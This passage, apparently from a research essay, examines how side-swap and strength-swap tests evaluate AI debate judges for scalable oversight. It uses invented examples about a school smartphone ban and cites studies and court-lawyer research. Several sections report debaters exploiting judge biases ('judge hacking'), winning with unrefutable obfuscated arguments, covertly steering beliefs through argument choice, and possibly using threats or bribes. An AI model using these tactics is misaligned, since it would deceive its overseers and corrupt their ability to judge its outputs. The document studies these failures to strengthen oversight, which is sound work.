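An experimenter can add other checks to the side swap to look for judges that pass it because of their priors. The table compares three invented judges on 100 policy questions. All three give stable verdicts on 90 of them, so they have the same flip rate. Judge P votes according to its prior, judge E follows the evidence, and judge R follows rhetoric that either debater would use for a given position, such as a moving story about a bullied child in support of a smartphone ban.

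| Result for the 90 stable verdicts | Judge P | Judge E | Judge R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the judge's verdict before the debate | 86 | 58 | 58 |
| Opposite of the judge's verdict before the debate | 4 | 32 | 32 |
| A judge with the opposite prior reaches the same verdict | 7 | 64 | 63 |
| Changes when the decisive evidence is missing | 4 | 47 | 8 |
| Changes when the same amount of rhetoric is missing | 4 | 6 | 41 |

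### A verdict before the debate

The easiest check is to ask the judge for a verdict, its prior, before it sees any arguments. Judge P's two verdicts match on 86 of the 90 questions, which suggests that the debates rarely mattered. Judges E and R each pick the position opposite their prior both times on 32 questions. A prior can't explain these verdicts, so they are the best candidates for further checks.

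When a verdict matches the judge's prior, the judge may have ignored the debate, or it may have had a good reason for its view and found nothing in the debate to change it. A verdict driven by the prior may also be correct. In the 2026 experiments, Claude Sonnet 4 without an assigned belief was no more accurate after the debates than before, so keeping its first answers would not have lowered its accuracy.

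How the experimenter asks the question can affect the judge's answer. Models take sides more often as judges than when they answer directly, so a model that calls the smartphone question "debatable" may still lean towards a ban. The experimenter should offer the same two options as in the final verdict and require a choice or a probability. Asking the judge to rate a bare "yes" and a bare "no" is less useful. In a test by Radharapu and colleagues, GPT-4o gave such answers very low scores because they contained little to assess.

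A single answer from the judge may also be unreliable. Carro and colleagues repeated and paraphrased their questions to identify the debaters' beliefs, and an experimenter can do the same for the judge. A model judge can give its pre-debate verdict in a separate session, so that it doesn't see that verdict when it reads the debate. Human judges remember what they said and may want to stand by it. The experimenter can check for this by asking only half of them beforehand and comparing the two groups' final verdicts.

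The judge's prior may come from the AI system under supervision. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies. In one, 192 people gave probabilities for the possible answers to difficult questions before and after talking to GPT-4, which they knew was usually right. Reading arguments for both answers first made people more accurate when GPT-4 was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. In the other study, people grew more confident in GPT-4's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

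If judges know which position the AI prefers, their verdict may be stable because they are deferring to the AI. The experimenter should either withhold the AI's preference or record the judge's pre-debate verdict after revealing it. The debaters should not know which way the judge leans. When Carro and colleagues told a model that the judge's views conflicted with its own, the model often chose to defend the judge's side.

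### Changes of mind in both directions

With a group of judges, the experimenter can count how many move towards each position. Suppose 100 judges start out evenly split, with 50 in favour of the smartphone ban and 50 against. Half of each group reads the debate in which S argues for the ban, and the other half reads the one in which W does. Nobody judges both debates, so reading one can't influence anyone's view of the other. The results below are invented.

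| View before the debate | Who argues for the ban | Number of people | In favour of a ban afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| In favour | S | 25 | 23 |
| In favour | W | 25 | 21 |
| Against | S | 25 | 10 |
| Against | W | 25 | 6 |

The ban wins 33 of 50 votes when S argues for it and 27 of 50 when W does, so the majority verdict is the same in both cases. Altogether, 16 people moved towards the ban and six moved away from it. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 19 experiments.

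After the debates, 88% of the people who had initially favoured a ban supported it, and so did 32% of those who had opposed it. The formulas for opposed judges give *r* = 1.37 and *m* = 0.62. The debates therefore favoured the ban, which would have about a 65% chance of winning with a neutral judge, but people's initial views had a much larger effect.

A lopsided panel could produce the same majority without any persuasion. If 70 of the 100 people had favoured the ban beforehand and nobody had changed sides, the ban would have won both debates by a wider margin. The majority verdicts would have passed the test perfectly, but a count of the people who changed their minds would have shown that the debates persuaded nobody.

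Some people change their answer because they were guessing. A group that starts with 20% correct answers, as the erroneous group did in 2026, will tend to improve if its members guess again. A comparison group that answers twice without reading a debate can show how much change to expect from guessing. In those experiments, the consultancy group partly served this purpose, and its average accuracy didn't improve. Even a change larger than guessing would produce doesn't show why people changed their answers. Judges E and R in the earlier table, for example, changed their minds equally often.

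### Recruiting opposed judges

If a judge who favoured a ban and a judge who opposed it both endorse the ban in both debates, neither prior can explain all four verdicts. Judges E and R pass this test on most of their stable verdicts, but judge P passes on only seven. The test doesn't rule out a leaning that both judges share. Two models may disagree about smartphones but both tend to decide moral questions by counting lives, and on some questions that tendency will affect the verdict more than the debate does.

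The ideal panel has judges who already disagree. An experimenter can recruit people with different views, as Rahman and colleagues did, or choose models whose pre-debate verdicts differ. Assigning a persona to a model is cheaper but less convincing. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o judges the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of individual participants, then had them judge the same debates. The model agreed with the person it was imitating 66% of the time, compared with 68% without a persona and 50% expected from guessing.

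Judges should also give their verdicts before talking to one another. In 2026, Carro and colleagues had panels of three Claude judges discuss the debates without requiring them to agree. 25% of judges with the minority view changed their answer, compared with 8% of those in the majority. An experimenter who collected verdicts only after discussion could mistake conformity for agreement between judges who started with opposing views.

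Judges who start with opposing views may also continue to disagree. On the smartphone question, one may care most about marks and bullying, and the other about a pupil's freedom. If each judge's verdict stays the same after a side swap, both verdicts pass the test even though they support opposite policies. If the judges disagree because their values differ, reporting both verdicts would be more honest than averaging them.

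### Taking out the evidence

An experimenter can also remove decisive evidence from the transcript and have the judge read it again, as Chang and Chang propose. If the ban won because of a large study of school bullying, a judge who follows the evidence should become less confident in the ban, or reverse the verdict, when the study is missing.

The experimenter has to remove the study from both sides of the transcript, including any rebuttals that mention it, and check that the edited transcript still makes sense. Cutting a similar amount of rhetoric from another copy helps separate the effect of losing evidence from the effect of shortening the transcript. In the table of invented judges, comparing the two cuts distinguishes judge E from judge R, whose results are otherwise almost identical. It also identifies judge P, whose verdict changes equally rarely after either cut.

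Chang and Chang propose another measure that tracks changes of belief during a debate. Adapted to a judge, it uses the probability *p*<sub>t</sub> that the judge gives to position A after round *t*:

warranted share = (sum of |*p*<sub>t</sub> − *p*<sub>t−1</sub>| over rounds with new evidence) / (sum of |*p*<sub>t</sub> − *p*<sub>t−1</sub>| over all rounds).

Suppose a judge starts at 0.50 for the ban and rises to 0.62 after a round with a new study, to 0.74 after a round that only repeats earlier points, and to 0.80 after a round with new attendance figures. Its probability has moved by 0.30 in total, of which 0.18 came in rounds with new evidence, so the warranted share is 60%. For a judge who votes its prior, both sums are zero and the measure is undefined, which is a warning sign. The measure only records whether the judge's probability changed in a round with new evidence, so a judge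 swayed by rhetoric in that round would get credit for following the evidence. Neither this measure nor the removal test has experimental results yet.

If removing one piece of evidence doesn't change the verdict, the judge may have had enough other evidence. The experimenter can then remove more until nothing of substance remains. If the judge's probability never changes, the judge probably relied on its prior or on rhetoric. Choosing which evidence to remove is hard, because the reasons a model gives for its verdict may not be the ones that produced it. For example, a judge could cite the bullying study but still pick the ban when that study is removed.

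A changed verdict shows that the judge used the evidence, but not that the evidence was sound, since an invented study would have the same effect on a judge who believed it. On moral questions, the verdict may depend on a value judgement rather than on evidence. If the judge endorsed the ban because it ranked pupils' welfare above their freedom, the experimenter would have to remove the argument for that ranking instead. If the verdict then stayed the same, the judge might have held that ranking before the debate began.

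## What a pass shows

Suppose the smartphone ban wins both debates in a side swap, and in a strength swap it still wins 75% of the time when the opposing debater is 400 Elo points stronger. Across that range of skill, the ban's success can't be due to a better advocate. The school board has little reason to fear that swapping the debaters would have led to the opposite policy.

A pass is informative because judges often follow the better advocate. In Khan and colleagues' most uneven match, swapping the debaters must have changed at least 73% of the verdicts. In the log-odds model, a 400-point rating deficit lowers the ban's log-odds of winning by 2.3. The ban still wins 75% of the time, which is log-odds of 1.1, so its own advantage *b* is about 3.4, enough to win 97% of debates between equally strong debaters.

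An experimenter needs many debates to support such a claim about a single question. If the ban wins all 20 debates against the strongest opponent, its true chance of losing could still be as high as 14%, since it would then win 20 in a row about 5% of the time. After 100 straight wins, that upper limit falls to 3%.

### How wrong a stable judge can be

When one of the two positions is right, each flipped pair contains exactly one correct verdict. That puts a ceiling on the judge's accuracy, as the count of flips showed, and also a floor. Let *f* be the flip rate and *c* the share of all questions on which the verdict is both stable and correct. Accuracy over the two debates is then

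*a* = *c* + *f*/2.

Since *c* can be anything from 0 to 1 − *f*,

*f*/2 ≤ *a* ≤ 1 − *f*/2.

| Flip rate | Lowest possible accuracy | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 20% | 10% | 90% |
| 50% | 25% | 75% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% |

Reducing the flip rate raises the judge's highest possible accuracy and lowers its lowest possible accuracy by the same amount. A judge that passes perfectly could have any accuracy from 0% to 100%.

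Other results from the swaps can't narrow the range. In the invented side swap on 100 questions, 72 verdicts were stable and 28 flipped. Suppose 60 of the stable verdicts are correct according to an answer key, so that accuracy is 60% plus half of 28%, or 74%. If the key marked the opposite position as true on every question, only 12 of the stable verdicts would be correct and accuracy would be 26%. The transcripts and verdicts would stay the same, and so would the flip rate, the double wins for S and W, the estimate of *d* and every tipping point in a strength swap.

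Reversing which answers are marked correct changes an accuracy of *a* to 1 − *a* but leaves every swap statistic unchanged. Accuracy therefore can't be calculated from them alone, since a judge who is right 74% of the time can have the same swap statistics as one who is right 26% of the time. Carro and colleagues came close to producing such a pair when they gave two versions of Claude opposite background beliefs, with accuracies of 93% and 8%.

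Only outside information can break the symmetry. If the experimenter assumes that the judge is right more often than wrong, the range in the example narrows to between 50% and 86%. Testing the judge on similar questions with known answers can support that assumption, but the experimenter must still assume that the judge performs similarly on the questions without known answers.

### Wrong positions that are easier to argue

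Some wrong positions are easier to defend than the right ones. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* used detective puzzles in which one debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The researchers chose as that suspect the innocent character with the most net "guilty" votes from readers of the puzzle. The visible clues may well point to such a character, and both S and W could use them. A judge who convicted the innocent suspect in both debates would pass the side swap.

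An ambiguous question can have the same effect. In a 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates about common misconceptions that their strongest judge had got wrong. In six of them, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater had found an interpretation that supported its answer. Any debater assigned that answer could have used the same interpretation. Word limits can also favour one position. A single striking study on bullying takes a sentence to describe, but a case built on twenty small effects may not fit within the limit.

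The usual reply is that lies are harder to defend than to refute, so the right position should gain as both debaters improve. This happened on Khan and colleagues' reading questions. On policy questions, an experimenter could treat a position as suspect if its advantage shrinks when both debaters get stronger. But Kenton and colleagues found no clear trend on tasks where the judge could see everything the debaters could. The relabelling argument also applies to trends, because whether a position's growing advantage favours the truth depends on which position the answer key marks as true.

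The Claude panels of Carro and colleagues give another reason for caution. When panels of three discussed a debate, a judge who was the only one right gave up the correct answer 26% of the time, while a judge who was the only one wrong adopted it 18% of the time. In panels of seven, the figures for minority judges were 17% and 9%. The wrong answers may have been more persuasive, or the judges who believed them may have held their beliefs more firmly. The pattern reversed in panels that mixed different models and personas.

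### Errors that both debaters share

A side swap exposes differences between the debaters, so it can't expose a knowledge gap they share. Suppose each question has one argument that refutes the wrong position, S and W each have a 70% chance of knowing it, and the judge picks the right position only after hearing it. The table compares debaters whose gaps are unrelated with debaters whose gaps are identical.

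| | Unrelated gaps | Identical gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Both know the argument (stable and right) | 49% | 70% |
| Only one knows it (flip) | 42% | 0% |
| Neither knows it (stable and wrong) | 9% | 30% |
| Accuracy over both debates | 70% | 70% |

The judge is equally accurate in both cases, but the flip rate falls from 42% to zero when the debaters have the same gaps. An experimenter could therefore improve a judge's test results just by choosing more similar debaters.

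*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that shared weights, data and training processes may make AI systems' outputs more correlated than people's. It adds that training under human review tends to leave the mistakes reviewers are least likely to notice. On the reading questions, debaters with the right answer sometimes lost because they had chosen poor quotes. If S and W both tend to overlook the same kind of passage, swapping them won't reveal the problem.

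Debaters from different developers are less likely to have the same gaps, though their training data may still overlap. An experimenter can also ask specialists to list the considerations they expect to hear, then check which considerations never came up in either debate.

### Errors in the judge

A random mistake by the judge may flip the verdict, but a systematic mistake favours the same position both times and makes the verdict look more stable. The judge's prior is one source of systematic mistakes, but a judge with no leaning on the question can still reason badly. In the 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues also examined 12 wrong verdicts on logic problems and traced 11 of them to the judge's logical errors. The losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in its opponent's argument, so a stronger debater would not necessarily have done better.

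Judges can also lean towards one verdict. In 14 of the 20 conditions in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, at least 70% of the judge's errors were endorsements of wrong answers. If two debaters took turns defending and attacking the same wrong answer, a judge with this leaning would tend to endorse it both times.

Rhetoric shifted people's verdicts in the detective experiment, and a verdict that depends on it can pass the test in a similar way. If S and W use equal amounts of jargon on both sides, the effect cancels out. But some policies are easier to describe in technical language than their alternatives, so either debater will use more jargon when defending them.

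Training can make such weaknesses worse. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) studies models trained on their own judgements without reference answers. This training assumes that a model's verdicts track whether answers are correct, and Zhou argues that the assumption fails for structural reasons.

Carro and colleagues use the term "judge hacking" for AI systems exploiting the biases and beliefs of their judges. By their account, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) show in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and propose diverse juries as a partial remedy. The diversity matters more than the number of jurors. If every pair of judges has errors with correlation *ρ*, then averaging *n* judges reduces random error only as much as averaging

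*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.9, seven judges are worth about 1.1. Even independent judges can't average away a bias that they all share.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) likewise reports that sampling a judge repeatedly adds little when its errors are correlated. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, increasing a voting panel of Claude judges from three to seven raised its accuracy only from 54% to 56%, a difference that could be due to chance. Human panels did better, with majority verdicts that were right 43% of the time before the debates and 63% afterwards.

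Another approach is to require that a win hold up even if the judge makes some errors. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction *ε* of questions, but nobody knows which ones. The debater attacking a claim may overwrite the human answers on up to that fraction of questions. With unlimited debaters, a claim can win only if the argument for it holds up despite those errors. A crude version for the smartphone debate would let the opponent strike out one of the judge's findings, such as that the bullying study is reliable, and then check whether the ban still wins.

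It is hard to decide which questions the fraction applies to. People may be wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could steer the debate towards that 1%. A judge's record on ordinary questions would then be weak evidence of its reliability in debates.

### Arguments too tangled to refute

A debater may also win with an argument that contains a mistake nobody can find. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe tests with human debaters and judges in which this problem kept appearing, including on physics questions. The opponent knew that the conclusion was false but not which step was wrong, and so could only say that each step had a small chance of being mistaken. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long but correct argument, so the judge has trouble telling a flawed argument from a correct one.

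To build such an argument, the debater chooses a subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. It argues that the subclaim supports the answer, then defends the subclaim in the same way. After many repetitions, it has either reached something true or collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything. If one of 200 steps is wrong and the judge can check five at random, the judge will find the mistake 2.5% of the time.

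Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a number of 617 digits. A primality test can show that it is a product of smaller numbers without finding them. To deny this, a dishonest debater picks some number *X* and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but if an opponent could reliably identify the false one, they could factor the number. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to fool a judge in practice, because the honest debater might be able to explain that factoring is much harder than running the test. They found their dishonest physics arguments harder to tell from honest ones.

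Both S and W could use a tangled argument for the wrong position that neither could refute, so the verdict would stay the same after a swap. The argument might rest on an economic model of a smartphone ban that makes 200 assumptions. A better honest debater won't help if finding the flaw takes more computation than any available debater can manage.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes rules under which such an argument should lose. One debater, the prover, divides its claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true. The prover must then identify a wrong estimate and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither debater can find a flaw, the estimator wins. Under these rules, an honest estimator can on average beat a dishonest prover with roughly the same amount of computation.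 An earlier preprint had an error in the main theorem, which three of the authors fixed by changing one definition.

That definition concerns how sensitive an argument is to small changes in the estimates. Suppose a conclusion requires 20 independent subclaims to be true. If each has a probability of 99%, the conclusion has a probability of 82%, but if each has a probability of 95%, this drops to 36%. An honest prover is sure of winning only with an argument that doesn't depend on such small differences, so the rules will reject some correct but sensitive arguments. In the proof, human judgement is also the standard for the small questions at the end of the debate, so the proof doesn't by itself protect against systematic errors in that judgement.

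### The range of skill in the test

A pass means little if the debaters were almost equally good. With *b* = 1, the side arguing for the ban wins 75% of debates when its debater is 20 points stronger and 71% when its debater is 20 points weaker. An experimenter would need roughly 1,500 debates in each arrangement to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. But against an opponent 400 points stronger, that side would win only 21% of debates. A report of a pass should therefore state the measured strength gap.

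Even a wide gap is evidence only about the debaters that took part. In the example at the start, with *b* at 3.4, the model predicts that the ban would become a toss-up against an opponent about 590 points stronger. That prediction assumes that a stronger debater is just better at the same things. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) raises the possibility that a debater might find a "bug" in the human judge, or turn to bribes and threats. The debater wouldn't need to be able to carry out its threats, as long as the judge believed them. A curve fitted to weaker debaters wouldn't show whether a stronger one could win in these ways.

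The evidence on what happens as debaters improve is mixed. In 2026 experiments, Kenton and colleagues first trained a model, with no opponent, to convince a weaker AI judge that its mathematics solutions were correct. The judge's approval kept rising while the model's accuracy fell. When a critic argued against the solutions, the judge's verdicts tracked correctness for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% for training on the answer key.

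The benefit depended on a word limit for critiques, and Kenton and colleagues think training through debate would probably lead to judge hacking without a restriction like this. They also discuss an experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious criticisms, even as the model writing the solutions became more accurate. So a judge could pass a swap test at the start of training and fail it later.

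*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* reports a simpler experiment in which the judge stayed the same. As the agents became more capable, the judge's accuracy fell with consultancy but stayed level with debate. However, debate was barely better than combining the judge's answers on randomly masked images. The opponent seems to have helped mainly by making the judge harder to exploit, which is a weaker reason for confidence than exposing lies would be.

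Human judges may also lose the advantage of knowing things that models don't, since that advantage shrinks as models improve. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed earlier work in which simple oversight methods had seemed to succeed, and concluded that this advantage had probably contributed.

An experimenter can somewhat extend the range of debater strength tested, without training a new model, by picking the best of several outputs. *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* reports that this is enough to reveal judge hacking in some cases. If a verdict changes with this modest boost, the experimenter doesn't need to wait for stronger models to find the problem.

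### Swap tests among other consistency checks

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) look for mistakes in decisions that people can't mark as right or wrong. They check whether a model's decisions obey rules that people can understand. A chess engine gave opposite evaluations of equivalent boards. GPT-4 forecast that sports records would move back and forth over time, although a record can only get better. An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's criminal record.

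A side swap applies the same method to debate, with the rule that exchanging the debaters shouldn't change the verdict. If the verdict does change on a question with one right answer, at least one of the two verdicts was wrong. But both verdicts can be wrong even if they match, just as a chess engine could give two equivalent boards the same wrong evaluation.

Checks that connect different questions can catch some mistakes that a side swap misses. Suppose primary schools should ban smartphones but secondary schools shouldn't. A judge who is wrong about both "should primary schools ban them?" and "should all schools ban them?" will reject the first ban and endorse the second. These verdicts contradict each other even if both stay the same when the sides are swapped. But a judge who opposes every ban will pass this check too.

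All these checks test only the verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater can usually choose among several winning arguments, and may use that choice to influence the judge's beliefs about something else. In their mathematical model, the amount of information a debater covertly conveys this way can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. In the smartphone debate, both debaters might keep citing studies that favor one manufacturer. The verdict could be correct and stable and still leave the school board with a biased view of the company.

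### Measuring the reward for truth

The agent score difference measures what a swap test leaves out, namely how much better an agent does by arguing for the truth. To calculate it, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, have an agent argue for the true answer in one run and the false answer in another. Each time, they record the probability that the judge gives to the answer the agent defended. The score is

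log *p*<sub>true</sub> − log *p*<sub>false</sub>.

If the judge assigns 0.8 to the true answer when the agent defends it, and 0.6 to the false answer when the agent defends that one, the score is about 0.29. A score of zero means the agent does equally well defending either answer, and a negative score means it does better defending the false one.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues prefer the agent score difference to judge accuracy because a judge can be accurate without providing any oversight. A judge that believes whatever a mostly truthful model says will usually be right, but the model would score just as well by lying, so the agent score difference would be zero.

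They tested it on 100 grade-school mathematics questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They reported results using a squared-error version of the score, which equals twice the difference between the two probabilities. In debates, agents arguing for the true answer received about 0.7 more probability than agents arguing for the false one, compared with less than 0.2 more in consultancy. The judge on its own gave the true answer 0.62 more probability than the false one, so debate improved on it only modestly.

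The calculation requires an answer key, and exchanging the true and false labels reverses the sign of the score. Without one, an experimenter can still find that, on the smartphone question, the judge gives the ban 0.8 when an agent defends it and the opposite position 0.6 when an agent defends that. A model trained with this judge would learn to favour bans, but the experimenter can't calculate whether that would make it more truthful. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that methods that do well on their benchmark may work that well only where the answers are known.

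### Right answers on questions of value

The accuracy bounds assume that one of the two positions is right, but debate researchers have defined "right" in several ways. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* uses the answer that the question's writer marked as correct. Barnes and Christiano thought the truth of a claim was too ambiguous a standard, so they had judges decide which of two answers was better. Their example of an ambiguous claim is "The King of France is bald", which is hard to call true or false because France has no king. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the right answer as the result of a long procedure that uses human judgement at some steps.

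If moral questions have answers that don't depend on anyone's opinion, the bounds apply to the smartphone ban just as they do to a mathematics problem. They also apply if the right answer is the one the judge would endorse after full reflection. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues draw a similar distinction between what a supervisor wants immediately and what she would want on reflection. Under this second standard, a flip means that one of the verdicts departed from the judge's considered view. A stable verdict may depart from it too, because a judge might consistently give too little weight to pupils' freedom and realise it only after living with a ban.

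Both positions may be reasonable, with neither being right. In that case, a flipped pair doesn't contain exactly one correct verdict, so the bounds are meaningless, and a pass shows only that the judge's preference didn't depend on who was arguing. The school board may still value that, for the same reason people don't want a court's decision to depend on which side could afford the better lawyer.

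Many policy questions also contain a factual part, and the bounds apply to that part on any of these views. For example, whether a ban reduces bullying has an answer, even if nobody knows it yet. An experimenter can hold a separate debate on that question and later compare the verdict with what happened in schools that introduced a ban.

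## What a failure shows

Suppose S wins both debates about smartphones, and both debates on most of the other questions in the test. Anyone who knows which position S defended can then predict the verdict without knowing the question, so the school board learns which debater is better but little about smartphones.

A reasonable judge could change the verdict when S and W swap sides. The judge sees only what the debaters wrote, and S and W write different things. If those differences are relevant to the question, a changed verdict may not count against the protocol, even though a policy's merits don't depend on who defends it.

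### Innocent explanations

When two positions are evenly balanced, a little extra skill can change the verdict without changing the judge's opinion much. The verdict flips if a judge gives the ban a probability of 0.53 when S argues for it and 0.47 when W does, but it also flips if the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. In log-odds, S's advantage is 0.12 in the first case (about 21 Elo points) and 2.2 in the second (about 382). Recording probabilities as well as verdicts makes it possible to distinguish these cases.

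A judge who finds a question close should report low confidence. A flip rate of 28%, as in the earlier invented example, limits accuracy to 86%. If the judge's confidence averages 95% over the same debates, the judge is overconfident by at least nine points. The experimenter can establish this without an answer key, as long as the questions have right answers.

S may also have found true and relevant evidence that W missed. Suppose the judge starts undecided and S, arguing for the ban, presents a sound study that multiplies the odds in favour of the ban by four. W finds nothing, and the judge moves to 80% in favour. In the swapped debate, S argues against the ban and presents an equally strong study of pupils who couldn't call for help. W again finds nothing, and the judge moves to 20%. Both responses are correct given the evidence in each debate, but a judge with both studies would be back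 at 50%. A school board that held only one of the debates would have acted on half the evidence.

Debate can't help a judge who never responds to better evidence. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that debate helped in some model pairings, where the critic gave the judge concrete grounds for rejecting wrong answers, such as an input on which a program failed. In those pairings, judges endorsed wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often under debate than under consultancy. A protocol that kept the stronger debater from influencing judges would also lose this benefit.

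Finally, W may have refused to argue, conceded, or written something irrelevant. A debate with only one advocate is closer to consultancy, so it gives little evidence of how the judge handles two opposing cases. Suppose that in the invented example, W refused in 9 of the 21 pairs of debates that S won. Without those pairs, S has 12 double wins to W's 7. Equally good debaters would produce a split at least that uneven 36% of the time, so most of the evidence for an effect of skill is gone. The experimenter should still report the refusals, because a debater that won't defend one of the positions is a problem in practice too.

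### What the theory assumes about the debaters

Irving and colleagues prove their main theorem for optimal play by agents with unlimited computing power. A debater who plays optimally for the right position wins however strong the opponent is. For real debaters, who don't play optimally, Irving and colleagues also require the two to be approximately matched, since a debater who is too strong may tell lies that the other can't refute. They propose matching the debaters through self-play, with the same model weights in both seats. A test that pits S against W deliberately breaks this condition, so a failure doesn't contradict the 2018 theory.

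Later work dropped the requirement that the debaters be equally able and instead set a minimum ability for the honest one. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives protocols in which the honest debater can win in a number of steps polynomial in the size of the problem, even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. If W meets the minimum, the theory covers a debate in which W defends the right position against a much stronger S.

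The minimum is demanding, though, because it requires an argument that people could check in full if they had the time, and an honest debater that can predict how people would judge any step of it. In the paper's example, a debater reviewing studies of caffeine and learning gives a 75% probability that people would find a particular study flawed. If the opponent objects, human raters examine the study, and the debater wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they may overestimate how well AI systems can predict human judgement. An experimenter could test this ability in W directly by having it predict raters' answers to narrow questions, which requires no answer key for the main question.

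Even a debater who meets the minimum can lose a single debate. When human judgements vary, the theorem guarantees the honest side at least a 60% chance of winning. At exactly 60%, a side swap would produce two right verdicts 36% of the time, two wrong ones 16% of the time and a flip 48% of the time. Taking the majority verdict of 101 independent debates would raise the chance of a right verdict to about 98%, and two such majorities would differ about 4% of the time. A high flip rate therefore contradicts the theorem only if it occurs between large majorities rather than single debates.

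Prover-estimator debate places different requirements on the prover and the estimator. An honest prover is guaranteed a positive expected payoff against an estimator of any size if it can answer every subclaim and its argument is stable enough. An honest estimator facing a dishonest prover needs somewhat more computation than the prover. The bound on that computation rises steeply with the number of subclaims per round, and going from two to four multiplies it by 128. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' proof also constructs the estimator in response to one fixed prover, so they recommend giving the estimator several training updates for each prover update.

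| Theory | What the honest debater needs | Does it cover a weaker honest debater? |
|---|---|---|
| Debate in 2018, practical version | Roughly the same strength as the opponent | No |
| Doubly-efficient debate | Enough steps to make the argument, and accurate predictions of human judgement | Yes, above the minimum |
| Prover-estimator debate, honest prover | Correct answers to all subclaims and a stable argument | Yes |
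| Prover-estimator debate, honest estimator | Somewhat more computation than the prover | No |

A side swap in prover-estimator debate therefore has to specify which debater is the prover and which is the estimator. If W is the honest prover and still loses on average, at least one of the theorem's assumptions has failed. The theorem doesn't cover the case where W is the estimator and loses to a dishonest S. The guarantees for the estimator are also averages over many questions, so one flipped verdict can't contradict them. The most uneven matches on record, in Khan and colleagues' tournament, were free-form debates that followed neither of the later protocols.

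### Matched debaters in practice

A defender of debate can reply that developers will use two copies of one model, so unequal matchups like S against W, where debate failed, won't arise in practice.

Even two copies of the same model can be unequal on a particular question, because one finds better evidence or has to argue against a belief they share. Training can also make them unequal. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both agents become honest and forget how to expose lies because neither tells any, so when one starts lying again, it wins for a while.

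The log-odds model shows how much such differences could matter. Suppose two copies are equal on average, but one's lead over the other varies between debates with a standard deviation of 1, or 174 Elo points. If the ban's advantage *b* is 1, the debater opposing the ban will be the favourite in 16% of debates. If *b* is 3, this happens in about one debate in 700. Using unequal debaters deliberately creates gaps that also arise by chance between matched ones, so how seriously to take a failure depends on the size of the gap.

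Courts have the same problem, since they can't guarantee equally good lawyers. Anderson and Heaton (2012) measured the effect in *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?*, using a Philadelphia rule that sent every fifth murder defendant who couldn't afford a lawyer to the public defender's office. Judges appointed private lawyers for the others. Of the 3,157 defendants in the study, 480 started with the public defender and 2,677 with appointed lawyers. Because the rule ignored the facts of the case, the two groups should have been similar in everything except their lawyers.

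In the first group, 19.5% received life sentences, compared with 26.2% in the second. This gap understates the lawyers' effect because many defendants changed lawyers. By the formal arraignment, 59% of the first group had a public defender, but so did 16% of the second. Dividing the difference in life sentences by the difference in representation gives an effect of about 15 percentage points. After adjusting for the defendants' backgrounds and charges, Anderson and Heaton estimated the effect at 16 points, a 62% reduction. Expected time in prison fell by 24%.

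Murder convictions fell by 19%, although without the adjustments the estimate was about half as large and could have been due to chance. The share of defendants guilty of at least one charge didn't change significantly. Public defenders' clients were 21 percentage points more likely to plead guilty, so part of the benefit probably came from bargaining for lesser charges. Public defenders were salaried and worked in pairs, with investigators, whereas appointed lawyers received a flat $1,333 for preparing a case that ended before trial. Better preparation corresponds to S finding evidence that W missed. That may explain why a judge or jury reached a different result, but a defendant's sentence still depended on their place in a queue.

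Codefendants offer a closer comparison because much of the evidence against them is the same. Shem-Tov's *Make or Buy?* compares codefendants in San Francisco who had different types of lawyer, assigned in a way that was plausibly as good as random. Public defenders reduced the chance of a prison sentence by 22% and the length of sentences by 10%. The differences were larger in more serious cases, according to Shem-Tov's *Are Public Defenders Better at Indigent Defense than Court-Appointed Attorneys?* (2018).

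Individual lawyers also differ. Mikdash, Hoekstra and Oh (2026), in *Attorney Value-Added and Racial Disparities in the Criminal Justice System*, studied minor criminal charges in a Texas county that assigned lawyers by rotation. Overall, 53% of charges were dismissed, and replacing a lawyer at the 10th percentile with one at the 90th raised the chance of dismissal by 6 percentage points. The better lawyers had less experience and were less likely to have attended a top law school. Matching lawyers by credentials would therefore not have matched them by skill, and matching debaters by model size or benchmark scores could fail for the same reason.

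All three court studies resemble a strength swap on one side, since nobody exchanged the prosecution and the defence. They show that people can keep a system and try to improve it even though it depends noticeably on its advocates, but not how much dependence is acceptable in a debate between AI models, where the weaker advocate is much easier to replace.

### Diagnosing one flipped verdict

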